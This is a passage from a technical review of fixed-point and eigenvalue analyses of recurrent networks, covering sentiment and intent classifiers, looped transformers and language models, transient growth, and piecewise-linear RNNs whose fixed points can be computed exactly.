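with one term for each eigenvalue λₐ. The vectors rₐ are the ordinary eigenvectors, also called right eigenvectors, and give the direction in which each mode moves the state. The left eigenvectors ℓₐ satisfy ℓₐJ_rec = λₐℓₐ, and we scale them so that ℓₐ·rₐ = 1. The number ℓₐ·p is the amount of the push that goes into mode a.

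The left and right eigenvectors of a mode can point in very different directions. For example, a two-dimensional system in which J_rec has rows (0.99, −0.49) and (0, 0.5) has eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.5, with time constants of about 100 steps and 1.4 steps. The right eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the left ones are (1, −1) and (0, 1). In this example the score is the first coordinate, and the table shows how three different pushes affect it over time.

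| Push p | ℓ₁·p | Score at once | After 1 step | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The first two pushes have the same immediate effect on the score, but the effect of the second disappears almost completely within ten steps. The third has no immediate effect, yet after 50 steps it has contributed as much as the first. A word's immediate effect on the score can therefore be misleading, because its long-run effect depends on ℓ₁·p.

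In the LSTM, the product ℓ₁·p has opposite signs for positive and negative words and is near zero for neutral ones, at fixed points all along the line. The matching right eigenvector r₁ points along the line, so positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions along it, and neutral words hardly move it. A word such as "delicious" moves the state to a neighbouring slow point, where it stays until another informative word arrives. The team found much the same arrangement in the other architectures and datasets, although the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

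### How well the linear account predicts the network

Linearising at the nearest fixed point predicts the LSTM's next state to within about 10%, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The team measured the error relative to the size of the state, and the state changes little at most tokens, so predicting no change might also score well.

The errors also build up, and the linearised LSTM classifies reviews much less accurately than the full one. Yet a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. The larger loss of accuracy therefore comes from combining approximations of a nonlinear network, rather than from linear dynamics themselves.

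Smith and colleagues reduced these errors by training an RNN together with its own linear approximation. A second network chooses where to linearise for each state, and the training penalises differences between the approximation and the RNN. On a three-bit task and a task that requires adding up one of two noisy inputs, the approximation could run through whole trials with less error than the usual method makes in a single step. But on the three-bit task the joint training also changed the RNN's fixed points, so the method works partly by making the RNN itself easier to explain.

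A running total cannot account for word order, which matters in phrases like "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review, and a GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, to roughly the bag-of-words level. They then looked for words that change the input Jacobian, and therefore change the effect of the words that follow. These included "not" and "extremely", which push the state off the line to a region where the following words have different effects. The state returns to the line over 5 to 10 tokens.

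Most of this detour happens in two directions, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. Neither is visible in the plot of the two highest-variance directions, where the line was first seen. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed them from the state at every step, the network stopped responding to context but still added up sentiment. They also built a bag-of-words model with temporary modifier effects and extra weight on the start and end of a review. Its accuracy on Yelp was 95.63%, compared with 93.57% for the plain version and 95.84% for the GRU. I find this the most convincing evidence for their explanation, because a separate model built from it recovers about 90% of the GRU's advantage over the plain version.

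### What thousands of networks have in common

Maheswaranathan, Williams and the three colleagues who worked with them on the sentiment study also tested how much such results depend on the choice of network. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, producing sine waves, and adding up one of two noisy inputs. They varied the architecture, the nonlinearity, the number of units and the strength of the penalty on large weights, and trained each combination from 30 random starting points.

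They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation could line up the states of two networks given the same inputs. The results depended heavily on the architecture and the nonlinearity, such as ReLU or tanh. In the noisy-input task, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. A high similarity score between a network and a brain recording may therefore be weak evidence that they compute the same thing.

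The fixed points varied much less. For the three-bit task, the team started each network 100 times near every fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The resulting maps of the routes between fixed points were very similar across architectures. In the sine-wave task, the networks had the same kind of unstable central fixed points that Sussillo and Barak had found.

The noisy-input task was a partial exception. Every architecture had an approximate line attractor, but the arrangement of points along it still depended on the nonlinearity. The vanilla RNN stored the total in a single mode with an eigenvalue near 1, while the gated networks spread it over several modes.

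The comparison required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the team kept only those with the most common number. This removed less than 10% of the networks, but they were the ones most likely to differ from the rest. A larger concern is that all the networks learned by similar methods. Qian and Pehlevan had to penalise similarity to the usual solution before they found three-bit networks without stable memory states.

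In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) offer an explanation for why training so often finds a line attractor. They study a linear network that must reproduce a number after a delay. If the delay is at least as long as a single unit's time constant, the solution with the smallest weights uses one mode that barely decays, much like a line attractor. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds a similar solution. If the network must instead keep its total activity low, it does better with long chains that amplify the signal just before it is needed.

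This suggests that the line attractor is common partly because training favours small weights. A brain may face other pressures, such as the need to limit the energy its activity uses, so the shared fixed points only indirectly support claims like the line attractor reported in the mouse hypothalamus. Under ordinary training, though, the pattern is consistent. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) reports that a diverse set of RNNs trained to remember an angle all had a slow surface of states that approximates a continuous attractor.

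### More than two classes

With two classes, the network needs to store only one number, the balance of evidence between them. With N mutually exclusive classes, N − 1 numbers are enough, because the standard output function, the softmax, depends only on the differences between the class scores. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that slow points filled a two-dimensional triangle for three classes of news article and a three-dimensional tetrahedron for four.

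Relationships between the classes can change the number of dimensions a network uses. Networks that predicted one to five stars used two dimensions rather than four, one roughly for sentiment and the other for intensity. When a text could have two independent labels, the slow points formed a square, because the network had to keep two separate totals.

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, tested this picture on SNIPS, a dataset of 14,484 voice-assistant requests. Each request has one of seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather, so one would expect six dimensions. In one comparison, the GRU and vanilla networks needed only four to account for 95% of the variance, and the LSTM needed five. The number also depended on network size.

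They searched for fixed points at zero input from more than 25,000 starting states, again with a cut-off of 10⁻⁸. They report a short list of separate points rather than a continuous surface.

| Network | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

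The lists may be incomplete. The counting rule from the three-bit network also applies to these networks, provided no eigenvalue is below −1. Points with an even number of unstable directions should then outnumber those with an odd number by one. The list for the 10-unit GRU has six of each, so either the search missed a point or one of the twelve is only a slow point.

None of these networks has an attractor for each intent. Yet in every network examined, the states at the end of a sentence form seven distinct clusters, and each cluster lies in nearly the same direction as the readout weights for its intent. The 16-unit GRU has three attractors, so at least four of its clusters have no attractor of their own. The missing attractors need not hurt accuracy, because the readout uses the state right after the last word, regardless of where the state would go later.

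Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues suggest that sentences pass through a hierarchy of saddles on the way to their clusters. The list of saddles alone does not establish this. Establishing it would require a test like the one in which Sussillo and Barak varied an input's strength and watched the trajectory approach the saddle.

They explain the networks' mistakes using the clusters rather than the fixed points. They trained a 64-unit GRU on ATIS, a set of airline queries, about 74% of which have the same intent. It was 93.7% accurate overall but failed completely on questions about meals, which had six training examples and formed no cluster. Questions about flight numbers formed a fairly clear cluster, but the readout weights did not point toward it, and the network correctly identified only a quarter of these questions.

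### When the input changes at every word

All these are fixed points of the network with its input held at zero, but a network reading a sentence receives a new input at every step. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) formally describes such a network as applying a sequence of different maps, determined by the sequence of inputs.

In principle, fixed points can be completely misleading about how such a system behaves when its input changes. Sontag (2009), in *An observation regarding systems which converge to steady states*, constructs a system that comes to rest under every constant input but behaves chaotically under a sine wave. One part of it follows the chaotic Lorenz equations at a speed controlled by a filter that responds only to changes in the input. The motion therefore dies out when the input is constant and continues when it oscillates.

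Eigenvalues have the same problem. Suppose one word's Jacobian has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and another's has rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). The only eigenvalue of each is 0.5, so repeating either word eventually shrinks displacements. But if the two words alternate, some displacements grow by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps.

The usual approach is to find the fixed points under constant input, linearise around them, and then treat each word as a push on the state. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues set out these three steps but carry out only the first for their fixed points. Whether the approach works depends on how strongly the inputs change the dynamics. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a favourable case in which weak, bounded forcing turns each fixed point into a moving "anchor trajectory" with the same stability. A word like "horrible" may not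 count as weak forcing. Along the line, a change in the slowest eigenvalue from 0.999 to 1.001 would also be enough to turn slow decay into slow growth.

Direct evidence suggests that zero input is a reasonable choice for sentiment. In the 2019 sentiment study, the average word vector was within 0.008 of zero, and linearising around that average instead of zero gave the same results. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also added 50 filler tokens to the end of every Yelp review, and the GRU's test accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points, as expected if the network stores its total on a line of slow points.

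The same test would be informative for the intent networks. If the 16-unit GRU has only three attractors and no other long-term behaviour, it should no longer be able to distinguish all seven intents after a long enough stretch of zero input.

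## Image and language models that apply the same block repeatedly

A network that reads text receives a new word at every step, so researchers had to hold its input at zero to find fixed points. Some newer networks take in their whole input at the start and then apply the same block of layers to their latent state repeatedly, so their input is already constant while the state changes.

An ordinary deep network with 24 layers applies 24 different functions in sequence, so there is no single map to iterate. A looped network reuses its weights, and its state after each pass through the block follows

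h(t+1) = F(h(t), e),

where e is an encoding of the input. This is the update rule of an RNN with depth in place of time, and each input gives a map with its own fixed points and Jacobians. Looping adds computation without adding weights, and *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) notes that several groups have released looped language models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters.

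### How the input sets the fixed point

The simplest design uses the input only as the starting state and then iterates h → F(h), so every input shares the same map and the same fixed points. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves that for almost all weights these fixed points are isolated from one another, so the input can only determine which one the loop reaches. For example, the map h → tanh(2h) has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. Any positive start converges to about 0.96 and any negative start to about −0.96, so the limit depends only on the sign of the input.

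The proof works by showing that no Jacobian at a fixed point has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. It assumes that the network is smooth and that its derivatives satisfy an independence condition, which Labovich argues is mild but does not prove for transformers. A perfect line of fixed points would need an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along its length, so the result may also explain why the text classifiers had a line of slow points instead. A loop that stops after a few passes could use slow points in the same way, so the theorem limits only what remains after many passes.

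The alternative is to feed e back in at every pass, which engineers call input injection or recall. In the one-dimensional loop h → ah + be, the fixed point is h* = be/(1 − a), so it varies smoothly with the input. For a general loop with an attracting fixed point, the sensitivity is

dh*/de = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂e,

where J is the Jacobian with respect to h at h*. An eigenvalue close to 1 makes the fixed point very sensitive to the input and also slow to reach. In the one-dimensional loop, raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 makes both the sensitivity and the convergence time about ten times larger.

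Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess, sudoku and prefix sums, where the network keeps a running total over a string of bits. The prefix-sum networks were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings. Every network without injection scored 0% on the longer strings, while the best networks with injection solved the task. Injection alone was not enough, though. Normalising the state after each pass raised the best score on the harder puzzles by 13 percentage points for sudoku and 4.5 for chess.

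### A fixed point that moves at every tick

The Continuous Thought Machine classifies an image in 50 steps, called ticks. A conventional network first turns the image into 196 feature vectors, which stay the same across ticks. At each tick, the machine attends to some of these features and combines the result with the activity of its 4,096 neurons to compute their new activity. It also keeps a memory, which is roughly a running average of the products of pairs of neurons' activities. This memory determines the prediction and which features the machine attends to next.

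In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan froze the memory and each neuron's recent history at a chosen tick, which turns the tick into an ordinary map from states to states. Iterating this map led to a fixed point for 3,055 of 3,072 image-tick pairs. To look for other attractors, Hannagan restarted frozen maps 3,456 times, from random states and from other images' states. Every run ended at the fixed point already found for that image and tick. Each tick therefore appears to have one attracting fixed point, although this search could not find saddles and might have missed an attractor that draws in only a few states.

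In the real network the memory keeps changing, so the state never settles at any of these fixed points. Over 128 images, the state lagged behind the moving fixed point, at a mean distance of 5.9 from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. The state at each tick comes from applying the previous tick's map once, which typically removes 89% of the distance to that map's fixed point. The memory then changes, which typically moves the fixed point by 37 units. Any strongly attracting map with a moving fixed point would produce a similar lag, so the distance the fixed point moves is more informative than the lag itself.

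Two controls by Hannagan show that these attracting fixed points come from the architecture rather than from training. An entirely untrained network had attracting fixed points wherever the iteration settled, with a median spectral radius of 0.05. A network with trained image features but an untrained recurrent part also had them, with a median of 0.24, compared with 0.15 after full training. The second control is the fairer comparison because both networks receive the same image features, and it shows that training made the attraction only moderately stronger.

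### Growth before decay

Training had a larger effect on something that the eigenvalues do not measure. Eigenvalues determine how fast a displacement decays in the long run, but they can be badly misleading about the first few steps. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, illustrates this with a Jacobian whose rows are (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the spectral radius is 0.9 and every displacement eventually vanishes. However, the second coordinate feeds into the first with a weight of 5. A displacement that starts as (0, 1) becomes

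(5k · 0.9^(k−1), 0.9^k)

after k steps. At first the factor k grows faster than the power of 0.9 shrinks. The table compares the length of this displacement with its length when the 5 is replaced by 0.

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the 5 | 1 | 5.1 | 16.4 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.015 |
| With 0 instead | 1 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |

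The displacement grows about nineteenfold before it decays, and it takes 55 steps to fall below its original size. In a nonlinear network, growth like this could carry the state out of the region where the linear approximation holds. A stable fixed point may therefore attract only states that start very close to it.

The operator norm measures the first step of this growth. It is the largest factor by which applying the matrix once can stretch a displacement, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ. Here it is 5.16. The spectral radius never exceeds the operator norm, and the two are equal when J is normal (JJᵀ = JᵀJ), so a gap between them shows that J is non-normal.

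The operator norm, like transient growth in general, depends on the units. For any matrix with a spectral radius below 1, there is a way of measuring distance in which every displacement shrinks at every step. Hannagan uses this fact to prove that the image classifier's fixed points are locally unique. A claim about transient growth therefore needs a reason for using the chosen units, such as that they are the activities of actual neurons.

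In those units, the trained image classifier had a median operator norm of 3.2 at its fixed points, and the largest was 74. Only a few directions grow, and the network shrinks a typical displacement to about 7% of its size in one tick, so random pushes would not have revealed this. In the untrained network, the operator norm was below 1 everywhere. Training raised the ratio of operator norm to spectral radius from about 7 to about 23. The growth is probably brief. In a two-dimensional system like the one above, with 0.15 in place of 0.9 and 3.2 in place of 5, the displacement would be slightly below its original size after two steps.

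Nobody knows what the amplification is for. Hannagan tested whether it explains the waves of activity that travel across the network's neurons, but a neuron's position in the amplifying chain was unrelated to when it became most active. Two smaller versions of the machine, trained on simpler image datasets, had typical operator norms below 1, so those tasks do not seem to require amplification. However, the smaller versions also have 128 neurons instead of 4,096, so it is hard to tell whether the size or the task accounts for the difference.

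Looped transformers can be non-normal before any training. Buehlmaier studied small, randomly initialised ones that add a fixed fraction of the old state, the carry, to the block's output. With a carry of 0.3, the operator norm averaged 1.88 and the spectral radius 0.84. Non-normality also does not guarantee good performance. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) reports operator norms 4 to 5.4 times the spectral radius in recurrent networks that solved their tasks, but 17.7 times in a Neural GPU, an older recurrent design, that drifted to zero. A large ratio in a trained network is hard to interpret without the same measurement on an untrained copy.

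### Which looped language models settle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four language models for 128 passes on 256 grade-school maths problems. They used the last state as an approximate fixed point and measured how quickly the earlier states approached it. Three of the models were trained as looped models from the start, and the fourth, Retrofitted Llama, was converted from an ordinary language model.

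| Model | Typical passes in training | Input injection | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | yes | yes |
| Parcae (770 million parameters) | 8 | yes | yes |
| Ouro (1.4 billion parameters) | 4 | no | no |

Each model's block contains several layers, and the state usually differs from one layer to the next even after the model has settled. Suppose the block consists of layers B₁ and B₂, and x is a fixed point of the whole pass, so B₂(B₁(x)) = x. Applying B₁ to both sides shows that B₁(x) is a fixed point of the pass that starts at the second layer. The state therefore visits the same points in the same order on every pass, which Blayney and colleagues call a cyclic fixed point. Measured at the same layer on each pass, the state is constant. The choice of starting layer does not affect stability, because the Jacobians of the two passes are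 products of the same matrices in a different order and have the same eigenvalues.

When the state settles, attention patterns settle too. An attention layer uses the current state to compute how much each token draws on the others, and its weights are the same on every pass, so similar states produce similar patterns. Blayney and colleagues prove that the change in the pattern is at most proportional to the change in the state. Stable attention over a few passes is only weak evidence of a fixed point, however. Ouro's attention patterns were very similar from one pass to the next over its first eight passes and drifted away later, although its state never settled.

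Ouro differs from the other three models in several ways, so the comparison alone cannot show why its state fails to settle. Blayney and colleagues therefore built untrained 12-layer models with different designs. None was stable without injection, and most became stable when it was added, but those with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers were unstable either way. As in the image classifier, whether the state settles depends largely on the architecture.

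The linear part of the update is part of the explanation. Without injection or normalisation of the state itself, each pass adds something to the old state, so the linear part is the identity matrix, which has a spectral radius of 1. Injection replaces the identity with a learned matrix, whose spectral radius is 0.48 in Retrofitted Llama. But the spectral radius of the full Jacobian can be much closer to 1. In Buehlmaier's random networks, a carry of 0.3 went with a full spectral radius of 0.84, and one of the ten networks did not settle within 20,000 passes. Limiting the carry keeps the state bounded and guarantees that a fixed point exists, but the state may never reach it.

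Blayney and colleagues tested whether stability matters for performance by training versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which they set the carry by hand. They trained every version with at most 16 passes. With a carry of 1, the state kept growing and the model became worse at predicting text beyond 16 passes. With a carry of 0.25, its predictions stayed about as good up to 128 passes.

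An average over a whole text also hides large differences between tokens. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) tracked how much each token's predictions changed from one pass to the next in a small model trained with eight passes on average. The median token settled by the sixth pass, but 10% of tokens were still changing at the eighth and 0.1% at the sixteenth. Spaces settled first and content words last. Stopping each token once its predictions stabilised took an average of 4.94 passes and gave the same quality as running eight passes for every token. These results come from one model and one training run.

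On the maths problems, about 0.02% of the tokens in Huginn kept orbiting or drifting instead of settling, and a long system prompt that gave the model a persona raised this to 0.14%. These figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that an orbit could support the computation or could be a slowly decaying mode that outlasts it.

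*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes looped transformers that, for some inputs, oscillate around a fixed point without converging to it. Damping can fix this by moving the state only a fraction η of the way to its new value on each pass. The fixed points stay the same, but each eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian there becomes 1 − η + ηλ. An eigenvalue of −1.1 moves the state away from the fixed point, but with η = 0.5 it becomes −0.05, and the state converges quickly along that direction. Damping works for a small enough η if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1.

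Looped networks can lose a stable fixed point in different ways. In some networks from *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026), the fixed point disappears and leaves a slow channel like the ghosts that Sussillo and Barak described. In others, a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses the unit circle. The amount of rotation in the Jacobian at rest did not distinguish the two groups because their ranges overlapped, at 0.067 to 0.140 in one and 0.098 to 0.190 in the other. The paper instead identifies each type by following the eigenvalues as conditions change.

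### What convergence hides

Looped models are attractive partly because extra passes might let them solve longer problems than they saw in training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, tested whether measurements of the loop could predict which models would do so. They trained 64 looped transformers on two tasks: tracking whether the number of ones in a string was even or odd, and adding one to a binary number. All 64 were perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%, and from 10% to 95% even among networks that differed only in random seed.

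None of the usual measurements could be used to rank the networks by accuracy on longer inputs. Skipping a single pass never changed a correct answer in any of the 50 networks with enough solved examples to test. The Jacobians of successive passes were closely aligned in every network, with scores from 0.85 to 0.99. No similarity measure had a rank correlation with accuracy on longer inputs above 0.32 in absolute value.

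Suppose the state reaches a fixed point h* after ten passes out of twenty. Each of the last ten passes maps h* to itself, so removing one doesn't change the final state. The Jacobians on those passes are identical because each is the derivative of the same function at the same point. Both facts hold whether the first ten passes carried out a general procedure or a shortcut that fails on longer inputs. Changing the map only at the states visited early on would not affect the late measurements, as long as the path still led to h*.

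Real networks only approach a fixed point, but the argument still roughly applies. If each pass moves the state by at most ε and shrinks distances by a factor L below 1, the state stays within ε/(1 − L) of where it was, so the Jacobians can differ only slightly. In all 64 networks, the state changed by less than 1% per pass over the last third of the loop. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these small changes do not prove that the maps contract.

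The argument implies only that comparing late passes within one network is uninformative. The Jacobian at the fixed point may still differ between networks, and its eigenvalues may still contain information about generalisation. In three later groups of 16 networks, similarity between successive Jacobians had rank correlations of −0.61, −0.79 and 0.11 with accuracy on longer inputs. The first two are fairly strong, but many networks in the −0.79 group had never learned the task properly, which makes them easier to tell apart from the rest.

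In many language models, each token's state can depend only on that token and earlier ones. Buehlmaier proves that the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian are then those of the separate blocks that describe how each token's state affects itself. The terms that carry information from one token to another have no direct effect on the eigenvalues, just as changing the 5 in the two-dimensional example would leave both eigenvalues at 0.9. If a computation consists of passing information between tokens, the eigenvalues at the fixed point can fail to reflect it at all.

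Zhang and colleagues had more success with a measurement taken before convergence. For each position in the sequence, they recorded the first pass after which the network's answer no longer changed. On tasks that required combining a sequence of permutations, correct answers spread from left to right at a steady rate set by the training schedule. Networks trained with one pass per position advanced one position per pass, and those trained with one pass for every four positions advanced four positions per pass. The fraction of a 32-item sequence that a network completed within its usual number of passes predicted its accuracy at lengths 64 and 128, with rank correlations of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58 in the same three groups. These were small networks on artificial tasks, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on large language models.

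The fixed point may not contain the answer. In the Continuous Thought Machine, the prediction depends on a memory of the whole path. When Hannagan held the state constant after the fourth tick while the memory kept accumulating it, accuracy fell from 73% to 28%, even though the network became more confident. Feeding the original states into the memory in random order left the final accuracy at 72%. Final accuracy therefore depends on the variety of states along the path, but not on their order.

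Buehlmaier found an even clearer case in a small transformer that had to copy a symbol across a gap of six positions. Each position could attend only to itself and the one before it, so the symbol needed seven passes to arrive. The network was trained with eight passes and was always correct after eight. After ten its accuracy was 42%, and from twelve onwards it was no better than chance. The state still converged, and the fixed point was more stable than before training, with its spectral radius down from 0.84 to 0.72. At the eighth pass, where the output was read, the local spectral radius was above 1 on both inputs tested. Linearising at the fixed point would therefore describe the network accurately at passes where its output was no longer useful.

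Whether a model stays accurate when run for more passes than usual depends on how it was trained. Logan varied the number of passes during training, and the model predicted text as well after 32 passes as after eight, although training rarely went that deep. A smaller model always trained with four passes did much worse at any other depth. Buehlmaier varied the number of passes between 7 and 16, and the copying network stayed accurate within that range but not beyond it, so varying the depth does not always place the answer at the fixed point. Running a model well past its usual depth and checking its accuracy is a simple way to find out whether its fixed points are relevant to the task.

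## Piecewise-linear networks whose fixed points can be computed exactly

Most of the fixed points described so far came from numerical searches, which can miss points and depend on a chosen tolerance. In one class of networks, which use the ReLU function max(0, z), the fixed points are the solutions of a finite list of linear equations. The ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a network that adds up ReLU outputs is piecewise linear.

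### One linear rule per region

Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study piecewise-linear RNNs, which update their state z by

z(t+1) = A z(t) + W max(0, z(t)) + h.

A is a diagonal matrix, W holds the connection weights, h is a constant vector, and the maximum applies to each unit separately. Suppose we know which units are positive. The ReLU multiplies those units by 1 and the others by 0, so we can replace it with a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros:

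z(t+1) = F z(t) + h, where F = A + WD.

The matrix F is also the Jacobian. Unlike a tanh network's Jacobian, it changes only when a unit changes sign, so the linear description is exact throughout the region of state space where the signs stay the same.

A fixed point in that region must satisfy z = Fz + h, so the only candidate is

z* = (I − F)⁻¹h.

The inverse exists unless F has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, in which case the region has either no fixed point or a continuous set of them. If the candidate lies outside the region whose rule produced it, it is a virtual fixed point, because a different rule applies there. A real fixed point lies inside its own region, and the eigenvalues of F determine its stability.

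A network with a single unit shows both cases:

z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + max(0, z(t)) + h.

The slope is 0.5 below zero, so the candidate fixed point there is h/(1 − 0.5) = 2h. The slope is 1.5 above zero, so the candidate there is h/(1 − 1.5) = −2h.

| | Candidate from the rule below zero | Candidate from the rule above zero |
|---|---|---|
| h = −1 | −2, real and stable | 2, real and unstable |
| h = +1 | 2, virtual | −2, virtual |

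With h = −1, every state below 2 converges to −2 and every state above 2 grows without limit, so the unstable point at 2 separates the two outcomes. With h = +1, there is no fixed point, and every state eventually grows without limit. The virtual points still determine how the state moves. A state that starts at −10 moves to −4, −1 and 0.5, halving its distance to 2 at each step. Once it is positive, the other rule applies, and its distance from −2 grows by 50% at each step.

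As h rises from −1 towards zero, the two real points approach each other, meet at the border between the regions and disappear. Eisenmann and colleagues call this kind of event a border-collision bifurcation. Sussillo and Barak's ghosts form differently, with an eigenvalue approaching zero as the attractor and the saddle merge. Here the slopes stay at 0.5 and 1.5 right up to the collision, so the eigenvalues don't show that it is near. The bottleneck left behind also slows trajectories much less. Getting from −1 to beyond 1 takes 16 steps when h is 0.01 and 34 when h is 0.0001. In the smooth example, dividing the corresponding parameter by 100 would make the passage ten times longer.

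### Too many regions to check one by one

Each ReLU unit is either positive or not, so a network with M of them can have 2^M regions, each with its own linear system to solve for a fixed point. A computer can easily solve the roughly one million small systems for 20 units, but 100 units give about 10³⁰. Finding cycles is harder still, because each of the k points on a cycle can lie in a different region, giving about 2^(Mk) combinations.

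Eisenmann and colleagues use an algorithm called SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points) to avoid checking every region. To find a fixed point, SCYFI picks a region at random and computes its candidate. If the candidate is real, SCYFI records it. If the candidate is virtual, SCYFI moves to the region where it lies and computes that region's candidate. After a set number of unsuccessful moves, it starts again from another random region. The limit is necessary because the moves can repeat endlessly. In the one-unit example with h = +1, each region's candidate lies in the other region, so the algorithm would alternate between them forever.

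In two-unit networks, the number of combinations SCYFI tried before finding a cycle grew roughly linearly with the cycle's length, whereas an exhaustive search would need exponentially more. In larger networks built around one known fixed point, the work typically grew polynomially with the number of units, or more slowly, depending on the eigenvalues. The proof of fast convergence holds only under certain conditions on the weights. Every point SCYFI returns is exact, and enough restarts will find them all, but the number needed isn't known in advance, so the list may be incomplete.

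The team also used SCYFI to track how a network changed as it learned to reproduce voltage recordings from a cortical neuron. In the trained network, the neuron's spiking corresponded to a stable cycle of 39 steps. The error sometimes jumped during training, and at one of these jumps an eigenvalue had reached 1. In the one-unit case, the fixed point h/(1 − a), where a is the slope, goes to infinity as a approaches 1. The team proved that the gradient used for training also grows without bound when a stable fixed point or cycle disappears in this way.

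Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* that a complete search for fixed points is possible if the weight matrix has low rank. Without the noise and the time constant, their networks follow x' = −x + Jφ(x), where J is the weight matrix and φ is a piecewise-linear function such as the ReLU. The rank R of J is the number of independent directions in which J can push the state. At a fixed point, x = Jφ(x), so every fixed point lies in the R-dimensional space spanned by these directions.

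Each unit's threshold cuts this space in two. If R is 2, the space is a plane and the thresholds are straight lines. The first line makes two regions, and the nth line adds at most n more, because it crosses at most n − 1 earlier lines. A hundred lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions. For a fixed rank R, the number of regions grows no faster than N^R, where N is the number of units.

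| Network with 100 units | Maximum number of regions |
|---|---|
| All ReLU, full rank | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| All ReLU, rank 12 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| All ReLU, rank 3 | 166,751 |
| All ReLU, rank 2 | 5,051 |
| 10 ReLU and 90 linear units | 1,024 |

The same geometry helps with the neuron model above, which has six latent dimensions and 20 ReLUs. Twenty thresholds cut a six-dimensional space into at most 60,460 regions, rather than 2²⁰, so one could check each region for a fixed point.

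Pals and colleagues compared their method with SCYFI on a rank-2 network trained to remember one of eight angles. Their method found all 17 of the network's fixed points, while SCYFI generally missed some when limited to the same number of matrix inversions. But SCYFI can be faster on some networks, and a complete search becomes impractical at moderate rank, as the rank-12 row of the table shows. Restricting SCYFI to the regions that a low-rank network can reach combines the two approaches.

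The last row of the table is an almost-linear RNN, introduced in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues, 2024). Only P of its M units are ReLUs and the rest are linear, so it has at most 2^P regions however large M is. The linear units still matter, because a good model of observed data often needs at least as many latent dimensions as measured variables. For the chaotic Lorenz and Rössler systems, these networks gave the smallest known piecewise-linear descriptions of the attractors. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2026) reports that sparsely nonlinear networks often match or beat fully nonlinear ones when data are scarce or the task requires switching between linear regimes.

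### The same idea in continuous time

*Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the update rule with a differential equation. Within each region the state follows z' = Fz + h, where z' is now a rate of change, so the candidate fixed point is −F⁻¹h. The solution within a region is a sum of exponentials, so a simulation can calculate when the state will reach the next border, jump to that moment and continue with the next region's rule, without small time steps.

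This also makes it possible to solve for limit cycles. Suppose a cycle crosses r borders. The unknowns are the time it spends in each region and the M − 1 free coordinates of its starting point on the first border. The trajectory must reach each border at the right time and return to its starting point, which gives as many equations as unknowns. A numerical solver needs an initial guess at the sequence of regions and the times, but it can find unstable cycles as well as stable ones.

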